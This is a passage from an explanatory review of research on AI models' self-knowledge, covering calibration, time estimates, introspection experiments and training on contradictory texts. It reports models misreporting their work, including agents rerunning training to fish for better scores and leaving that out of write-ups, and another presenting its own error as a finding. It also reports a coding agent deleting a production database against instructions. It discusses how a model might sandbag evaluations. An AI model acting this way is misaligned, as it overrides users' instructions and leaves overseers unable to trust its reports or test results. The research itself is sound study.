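Barkan and colleagues also worked out a utility function for each model, which measures how much it values each level of earnings. Their formula guarantees that utility rises with earnings, so the rise is not the sign of rationality they took it to be. At a cutoff of p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so p times the value of the next dollar equals (1 − p) times the value of the last one. If one dollar has positive value, so do all the others, for any cutoff between 0 and 100%. The models' forecasts and choices still went together, which is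 enough for inflated forecasts to lose the models money.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) used models' choices, rather than their stated confidence, to test whether they could predict their own success. In its Delegate Game, a model answers 50 questions and learns how often a simulated teammate gets them right. It then decides, for each new question, whether to answer or hand over to the teammate. Models tended to hand over the questions they had got wrong in a separate test, even after Ackerman controlled for how hard the questions looked. But the relationship was weak (partial correlations were at most about 0.3 to 0.5), and the models relied heavily on surface signs of difficulty. More recent models did better.

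Researchers worry that models might sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability on tests of dangerous skills. Poor self-prediction makes this harder, because a model has to know what it would score at full effort to hit a lower target. Suppose a model wants to score 50% and expects to score 80% at full effort. It would then try on five eighths of the questions and deliberately fail the rest. If its true success rate is 60%, it would score 37.5%. Barkan and colleagues think such undershooting would probably have been noticeable in the models they tested, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

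### Forecasts during the work

On a long task, researchers can ask a model for forecasts along the way without switching off its reasoning. The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported issue in existing code. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls (running commands or short programs) per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told it in the prompt that they would judge its forecasts, not its repairs.

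Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with the code. For most of them this didn't happen:

- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks themselves, became much less so.
- Just four of the ten models ranked their successes and failures significantly better at the end than after the first tool call.
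- The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, but it also crept up on the ones that they went on to fail. Several of them recovered when the researchers asked for a final estimate after they had submitted their work.
- Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

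In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found much the same in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The estimates were best calibrated when agents were prompted to look for bugs.

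A forecaster that does worse with more information may have a problem similar to one people have. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) recounts psychological findings that people who predict their own performance concentrate on their current plan and set aside similar plans that failed. Observers pay more attention to the track record and are often more accurate. An agent halfway through a repair has a context full of its own plan and its reasons for expecting the plan to work. A prompt to hunt for bugs may put it in a position closer to an observer's. This is only an analogy so far, but it would explain both results.

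### How long will it take?

People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that two OpenAI models overestimate how long theirs will take. The 68 tasks included summaries, stories, debugging and programs ranging from printing "hello world" to a regular-expression engine. Each model estimated how many seconds it would take, and Garikaparthi then timed it.

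| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation between estimate and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The overestimates of 4 to 7 times reported in the paper's summary apply only to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The median estimates of the two small open models were too short, and their correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

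The second experiment asked which of two tasks would take longer. Models got nearly all randomly chosen pairs right, because the durations usually differed by a factor of two or more and rules of thumb such as "code takes longer than a summary" were enough. Garikaparthi therefore compiled 26 harder pairs, on which the four models scored between 46% and 58%, about the same as chance. In 11 of these pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while a supposedly trivial task about swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right.

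A model guessing at random would do that badly about 3% of the time, so Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 was judging duration by apparent difficulty. This is plausible but not well established. Four models took the test, and if all of them had guessed at random, the chance of at least one scoring two or less would be about 12%. The other three scored close to 50%. In four of the 11 pairs, the two durations also differed by less than a second, and no forecaster could be expected to predict a gap that small.

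In the third experiment, the models estimated how long each task had taken after finishing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. The fourth experiment used six longer tasks, such as building a web page or a test suite. GPT-5 completed each in 41 to 75 seconds, after predicting about 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o failed four of the six after running for about ten minutes on each, and in some cases then gave its time as 30 seconds.

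### Human durations and no clock

Garikaparthi argues that the training text is full of statements about how long tasks take people, but neither that text nor the context includes how fast the model runs. A model's speed also depends on its hardware. Garikaparthi estimates that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one. A model asked about its own speed therefore answers with something like a human duration.

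Some of the paper's other results fit this account. GPT-5 overestimated its durations by a median factor of about eight at minimal reasoning effort but under four at the highest effort, since longer reasoning brought the actual durations closer to human ones. GPT-4o's predictions for its four ten-minute jobs were also fairly good, between 0.4 and 2 times the real duration; a guess of several minutes is reasonable for a job that takes that long. Garikaparthi did not run the most direct check, which would be to ask the same models how long a person would need and compare the two answers.

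If the software timestamps every message and tool result, an agent can work out the elapsed time by subtraction, which should prevent errors like GPT-4o's 30 seconds. A single timestamp at the start of the conversation doesn't show how fast the agent is working. Forecasting is harder, but timestamps on earlier steps would give the model a record of its own speed to extrapolate from. It would still have no clock while writing a single long reply.

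Garikaparthi did not test timestamps but did run a small experiment that comes close. After GPT-5 had estimated and completed five tasks, Garikaparthi told it how far off it had been on one of them. Its average overestimate then fell from 13.2 times on those five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. Some of the improvement may be accidental because the tasks were different, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that models can't reliably correct themselves and calls for training with timing signals. The result could equally be encouraging, since the model had received only one piece of feedback. For now, Garikaparthi advises developers to log how long each type of task takes, tell the agent its time budget and have the software enforce the limit.

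### Newer models and their own work

Developers have since replaced all the models tested in these studies. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the strongest Garikaparthi tested was GPT-5. Ackerman tested models including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and Kaddour and colleagues published before any current flagship model came out. Nobody seems to have repeated the contract game or the timing tests on autumn 2026 models.

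The exact figures for overconfidence are probably out of date. Barkan and colleagues found a trend towards improvement among Claude models, and Ackerman found one over release dates, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so newer models aren't necessarily less overconfident. The lack of a clock is more likely to persist than the overconfidence, because making a model more capable doesn't give it a clock.

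Most of the evidence on current models is about how they judge work they have already done. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference may stop revising too early, or replace a colleague's better draft with its own.

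Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own output and sometimes made it worse. One possible reason is that a model checks its work with the same knowledge it used to produce it, so it misses the same mistakes. It may also favour a familiar style, which would bias its grades even if its estimate of its own ability played no part.

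*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, apparently overlooking its mistake a second time.

A model can also write a flattering report of work it has assessed accurately. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU is the type of chip that runs these models) to invent a new training technique. Neither came close to the human result that Epoch used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described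 its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Better calibration would not have fixed those reports, because the models' reasoning already contained the accurate assessment.

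## Models asked to describe their own inner workings

A chatbot's account of how it works, or why it did something, is harder to check than its forecast of its own success, which a user can test by waiting for the result. People often take these accounts at face value, but two incidents in the summer of 2025 show how misleading they can be.

### Grok's suspension and Replit's rollback

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the site. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. X gave no official reason for the suspension, so users asked Grok why it had happened.

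Rizwan's *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (2025) reported that Grok first called a screenshot of the suspension "a fake". It then gave different users different reasons. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported that these included its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, a technical bug, X's policy on hateful conduct, and incorrect answers that users had reported. Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, and wrote that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

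Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, and one of Grok's explanations may have been correct. But the decision came from X's staff or software. Grok's weights could not have recorded it, so Grok could have access to the reason only if someone had put it into the context or a search had turned it up. Without that information, Grok produced one of several plausible reasons in each conversation.

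A month earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the project's database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and posted, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

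The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent apparently couldn't read the guide. SaaStr lists the missing documentation among the causes of the incident, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) attributes the same explanation to Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. In its changelog for *August 1, 2025*, Replit announced that the agent now had access to the documentation. Without it, the agent's answer was a reasonable guess, because in many development tools undoing a code change leaves the database unchanged. Lemkin did not publish his full prompts, so outsiders can't tell exactly what information the agent had. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

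Better introspection would not have prevented either error, because the missing facts were about X and Replit, not the models' inner workings. But the Replit agent also made a claim about its inner workings when it said it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. No manual could confirm or refute that, and there is no sign that anyone examined the model's activations. A human programmer might well give the same excuse, and a model trained on human writing would have learnt that it fits the situation.

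### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check a model's account of itself only if they know what the model actually did. In March 2025 Anthropic published a clear example from simple arithmetic. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* presents it for general readers, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that traced the familiar-name mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the details.

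The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and traced which features contributed to its answer. Two calculations run side by side:

- One estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size lead to a sum somewhere near 92.
- The other works out only the last digit. Some features respond when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5, much as a person remembers an entry in a table.

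The model then combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. Neither calculation would have been enough alone, because the estimate is too vague and the last digit fits 15 as well as 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is taught in schools and does give 95, but the model had not used it.

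The mismatch arises because the model learnt to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded any weights that produced the right sum, and the weights it arrived at use an estimate and a table. The model learnt to explain addition from people's explanations, which describe carrying the one. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the calculation, so the two can differ without penalty.

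In the addition example, the model answered at once and explained its answer afterwards. A model that writes out its working before it answers may be different, because each written step becomes part of the context and can affect the next one. If it writes "carry the 1", it may then use the 1. People are not always reliable when they explain themselves afterwards either. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour without noticing.

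### Telling a report from a good guess

An inaccurate explanation shows that a model did not introspect successfully on that occasion. An accurate one is harder to interpret, because an outside observer might have guessed the same thing. It therefore usually counts as introspection only if the model has privileged access to its own workings, like the access people have to their own hunger.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent success that failed this test. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next token. Song and colleagues (2025) repeated this but asked for either a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual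 sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw only the request and the sentence inferred the temperature at least as well, so the original model was judging its output as any reader could.

The same problem can arise even when the right answers come directly from a model's activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model short sentences describing actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a baby that you hate her. They used a probe to sort the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

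Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offered a simpler explanation. If the groups mostly separate right actions from wrong ones, a model can learn that pattern from the examples and apply it to new sentences without detecting anything inside itself. To test this, they shuffled the right and wrong labels before training the probe, so that it measured a property of the activations that had no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

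In another version of the test, the labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. Here Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token before the model processes it. The classifier did at least as well as the model.

Singh and colleagues found the same in a test of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris might be given a document that names Rome. The model then had to predict which of three groups its activations fell into, based on how strongly they favoured one of the answers. On the measure for the original answer, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the embeddings for "France" and "Rome", and not the document, was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect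 the classifier was using something as simple as how common each name is.

These controls show that a model could pass the tests without privileged access, but not that the models tested did so. A model could sense its activations and still do no better than a classifier that reads the input. The shuffled labels may also have been harder to learn from a limited number of examples for reasons unrelated to introspection. A better test would change the model's internal state without changing the text, so that reading the text could not help.

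### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports an experiment of this kind on nine Claude models. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first released the results in 2025. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a word, such as "dust". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for many other words in the same prompt. The remaining list of numbers, v, roughly represents the concept of dust.
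2. Start a new conversation that does not mention dust. Explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and replies, replace the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection. On control trials, change nothing.

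A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to write the word for the concept. A model that had already written "dust" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

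Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 control trials. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate may not be zero, but it was well below the success rate.

Most trials failed, and the failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually did not detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the reply, and a model injected with "vegetables" produced the sentence "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At intermediate strengths, the concept sometimes appeared in a reply that denied any injection. One such reply reported no injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

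A model with this record is more trustworthy when it reports an injection than when it denies one. For example, if 50 of 100 trials contain an injection and the model detects one in five injections with no false alarms, all ten of its reports are correct, but 40 of its 90 denials are false.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. An injection might make a model say yes to everything, but injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no did not produce more yeses. An injection might also make the model more likely to mention the injected word, and reporting a thought would let it do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the word either way. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

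Lindsey proposes four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails here.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state changed. A model may accurately call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because training taught it to.
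- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through the model's own output, as it did when a model judged its temperature from its sentence.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in a certain state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and then write "love" only because of the stimulation.

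The successful trials meet the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. A model has to do more than repeat the concept to answer yes when asked about an injected thought, but it might need only a crude signal that something is out of place. The successful replies also contained details that nobody can verify. One described the concept of poetry arriving like "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", which may be made up, like the claim about carrying the 1.

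In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it made no sense, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude dismissed the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on those activations as well as on the text. The experiment also shows that a report can draw on a model's internal state and still mislead, because Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

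Lindsey also told models to think about a word such as "aquariums" while they wrote an unrelated sentence, and found that the concept became more active than when they were told not to think about it. That instruction named the concept, whereas Aoki and colleagues hid the target from the four open models they tested. The models had to write the same sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without being told that the score came from a probe of their own activations. To succeed reliably, a model would have had to adjust its activations using the scores alone. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and differed between models and sets of sentences. In one set, the probe's readings rose even when the scores were random or rewarded the opposite change.

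### An injected thought, or just something odd?

Lindsey's experiment has only two kinds of trial, and "someone has altered my activations" is true on exactly the same trials as "something unusual is going on". Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind, "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt includes text such as "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X", but the researchers do not alter the activations. The table compares two hypothetical models that can report either an injection or nothing.

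| Trial | A model that senses injections | A model that senses anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Injected concept | Injection | Injection |
| Prompt that creates an obsession | Nothing | Injection |

Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. Among the open models they tried, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed Lindsey's pattern of very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both also reported injections on gaslight trials.

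That alone might be unfair to the models, since they had to attribute the obsession to something and "injection" was the nearest available answer. So the researchers added a third option, manipulation through the prompt. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it chose "injection" far too often. Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with three.

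On the two-option test, Llama-3.1-70B detected injections much more often than Claude had. Singh and colleagues remark that if the test measured introspection, this 2024 model would be the better introspector. The comparison is rough, because Lindsey also required Claude to name the injected concept correctly. But it suggests that models can score high on this kind of test more easily than the word "introspection" implies.

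The three-option test also has a weakness, because it requires a model to identify the cause of an unusual state, and a model might sense the state accurately without knowing its cause. People can likewise notice that they are in a bad mood without knowing whether the news or poor sleep caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this point and conclude only that the models' reports don't specifically track interventions on their activations, which is a narrower claim than that the models can't introspect.

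### Noticing without naming

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a different doubt in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic* (2026). According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't identify the injected concept.

Some of Lindsey's results support the same conclusion. Lindsey also injected random directions, which represent no particular concept. When the injections were strong, Opus 4.1 noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it claimed to detect, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words even if it did detect a disturbance.

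Claude named ordinary concepts correctly in the successful trials, but this is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because the injection itself makes the concept's name more likely to appear. A model could detect a disturbance, begin a sentence such as "The thought is about", and finish it with whichever word the injection had made most likely. The name would then be correct for the same reason as in the "love" example. In that case, only the model's claim that there was a disturbance would be introspective.

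### How the reports arise

Since the spring of 2026, several groups have looked for the mechanisms behind these reports. Uzay Macar and colleagues found that models deny an injection by default. When a model detects signs of an injection, features that carry this evidence suppress later "gate" features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The familiar-name mechanism works similarly, with a default refusal that other features can switch off.

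Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced a comparable process in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They marked ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model where the injection was, if there was one. Only the position varied, so a general tendency to say yes could not produce the right answer. This mattered because injections in experiments by Hahami and colleagues (2025) had made models more likely to say yes to any question.

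The three models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are for concepts the researchers chose because the models located them well. When nothing had happened, the models still picked a position in 11% to 37% of trials on average, a much higher false alarm rate than Claude's. Llama did so in 87% of trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order. Changing the labels should not affect how well a model detects its own activations, so much of the variation probably comes from how it turns the signal into an answer.

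The study concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another. Two groups mattered:

- Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from a run without an injection, the model more often answered "none".
- One or two "router" heads in a later layer help to choose the position. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the word indicated by the routers.

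Zou and colleagues also tested whether unusual text alone could produce the effect. Instead of injecting a concept, they put the corresponding word into the prompt as one of the ten candidates, and the models rarely picked it out. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, but a single odd word is a much milder disturbance than an order to become obsessed with something.

Their main reply is that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, so the two aren't alternatives. In their view, a model's report is introspective if the model detects a change inside itself and the report depends on that change by an internal route, rather than merely translating it into words.

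In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues asked how difficult this detection is. They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published versions from every stage of training. They then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe, which predicted the altered sentence from the model's activations.

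| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe therefore found the sentence almost perfectly long before the model could report it. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time. An injection leaves a trace that spreads to later words simply because of how the network is built. In training, the model learns to convert this trace into an answer, which may require much less than a general ability to inspect its own workings.

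These figures come from the layer and strength of injection at which the released model did best. The researchers added the injected vector at the first layer and made it four times as long as a typical activation. When they injected it at layer 6, the model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%. Half the injections were random directions, so the model must have located at least 79% of those to reach 89.6% overall. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, accuracy on random directions was below chance. Results from one version of these experiments may not hold for another.

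### Reports of learned preferences

Injected concepts are artificial, and users are more likely to ask why a model made a particular choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One task was to choose washing machines for Kafka's character Gregor Samsa. Each character's preferences, such as how much weight to give noise and price, were random, so the models could not work them out from common sense. The models saw only the choices, never a statement of the preferences.

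After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences. When the model was asked to state its preferences as numbers, its answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, so the model had learnt to describe how it chose without being trained to do so. Smaller Qwen3 models learnt to make the choices almost as well but did not learn to describe them accurately.

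The researchers then compared the inner workings of models that described themselves accurately with those of models that didn't. In the accurate models, choosing and describing both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, describing still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended on layer 49. A likely explanation is that layer 49 comes too late for its output to reach the parts of the model that put knowledge into words. This would also fit the addition example, where the explanation and the calculation apparently come from different sources.

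These reports cover what a model has learnt over thousands of steps, not what it is doing at a given moment. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study that used the same method. One could also say that the model is reporting what it has learnt about Gregor Samsa, as it might for a real person, and that this looks like introspection only because of how it learnt it.

### Agreement and dispute

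The two sides disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialized. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the privileged access condition, because the prompt contains no trace of the injection. Rubin and colleagues say their findings do not rule out introspection. No one in the debate claims that a chatbot's everyday explanations of itself are reliable.

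Much of the remaining dispute is about how much the word "introspection" requires. Lindsey's definition is mainly about what the report depends on. Singh and colleagues want evidence of second-order computation, meaning that the model represents its own representations as such and doesn't merely react to them. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would call it introspective. Lindsey's fourth criterion is meant to exclude such cases, so the two definitions are similar as written. The researchers differ on how readily to believe that a model meets them, and higher scores on the same tests can't settle that. Whether a model that did meet them would have anything like a mind is a separate question.

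Researchers also disagree about how far the results extend. Lindsey found the strongest effects in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and suggests that introspection may improve as models become more capable. Among the other models, however, the more capable ones did not reliably do better. The critics tested smaller open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so neither their results nor Lindsey's show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

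It is also unclear whether a model that can notice a foreign concept in its activations can describe its routine computations. Researchers could test this with the addition example by altering the features that compute the last digit and checking whether the model's explanation changes along with its answer. If the model still described carrying the 1, its explanation would be no better grounded than before, however well it detected injected thoughts.

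## Models trained on texts that contradict each other

Pretraining applies the same rule to all documents, even those that contradict each other. If some pages date a battle to 1513 and others to 1514, a model could learn either date, or learn both and tend to give whichever one the wording of the question favours. Experiments on small models show how training treats such conflicts, and tests of larger models show how the conflicts affect answers.

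### The same problem, solved rightly and wrongly

In real text, true claims tend to differ from false ones in other ways. They may be more common or better written, so it is hard to tell whether training favours truth itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed these differences by training small models from scratch on artificial mathematics. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, along with their step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

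For example, one problem asks for a simpler form of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. Krestnikov's wrong solutions came in two kinds, which went into separate sets of training texts:

- Scattered errors, where the program makes a fresh slip in each problem. Here it might subtract 4x from 6x + 15 and get 2x + 11.
- A consistent false rule, where every problem of the same type contains the same mistake. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5. This is wrong, but it is as regular as correct algebra.

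The obvious test is whether a trained model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. With scattered errors, this test makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 50% to the right answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. The right answer beats any single wrong answer by ten to one, yet the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore listed every error the program could have made in each problem (12 on average) and calculated

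share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

A model that simply copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Scattered errors, against all possible errors | Scattered errors, against the one in the training text | Consistent false rule | Consistent false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
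| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a modest advantage over scattered errors. A second set of texts, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, gave almost the same figure, 59.4%.

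Small models put a lot of probability on wrong answers that never appeared in their training text, so their low scores don't show that they favoured the errors in it. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of texts with no errors, the correct answer's share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64% at 3.5 million. This measure could therefore miss a small model's slight preference for correct answers.

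The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share is a little under 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts get more probability. The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov made the same substitutions throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original only 46% to 49% of the time.

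When the false answers followed a consistent rule, the model favoured whichever version was more common. With the false rule in 60% of the texts, it favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Correct answers did better when the errors followed no consistent rule. With four different wrong solutions for every right one, a model that copied the frequencies in its training texts would give the right answer a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%.

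Scattered errors may do even less harm in practice than the shares suggest, because a user sees only the answer the model writes. If a dozen wrong answers split 41% of the probability, the right answer is probably still the most likely one. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained on scattered errors solved 53% of the test problems, compared with 36% for those trained on a consistent false rule.

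### A withdrawn argument

The paper's title comes from an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. The first version of the paper argued that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, which is often the true one. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and correct algebra takes less space to describe than thousands of unrelated mistakes.

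Its main evidence came from models trained on several false rules at once, with one chosen at random for each problem. The correct answer beat the wrong one 47% of the time with one rule and 79% with two, apparently because a mixture of rules is harder to compress. In the current version, Krestnikov measures the same models against all the possible errors. The correct answer's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule had only split the same probability among more false answers, as in the example of the ten wrong answers. Making a single false rule progressively longer to describe didn't raise the share either.

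Predictability fits the current results better. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on false answers that differed from the true product by one of ten fixed amounts. When a digit in the problem determined the amount, so that the models could learn to predict the error, the correct answer's share was 43% to 45%. When the error followed no pattern the models could learn, the share was 53% to 57%. The lower share may only mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic, not that they had moved towards the false system. Even when the error was predictable, the correct answer was more probable than the false answer the rule produced.

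The correct answer sometimes has the larger share even when the error is consistent. One false rule added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the later steps correct. Against this rule, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% in the model with 86 million parameters and a larger share in smaller models. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

The largest of these models is still hundreds of times smaller than the largest commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. Real documents also contain clues that the artificial problems lack. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in a one-layer model how training could produce an internal distinction between true and false statements. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, recognizing whether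 a text is truthful helps a model predict what comes next. That could help a large model discount an unreliable page, though it would help less against many false pages that agree.

### Planting false facts

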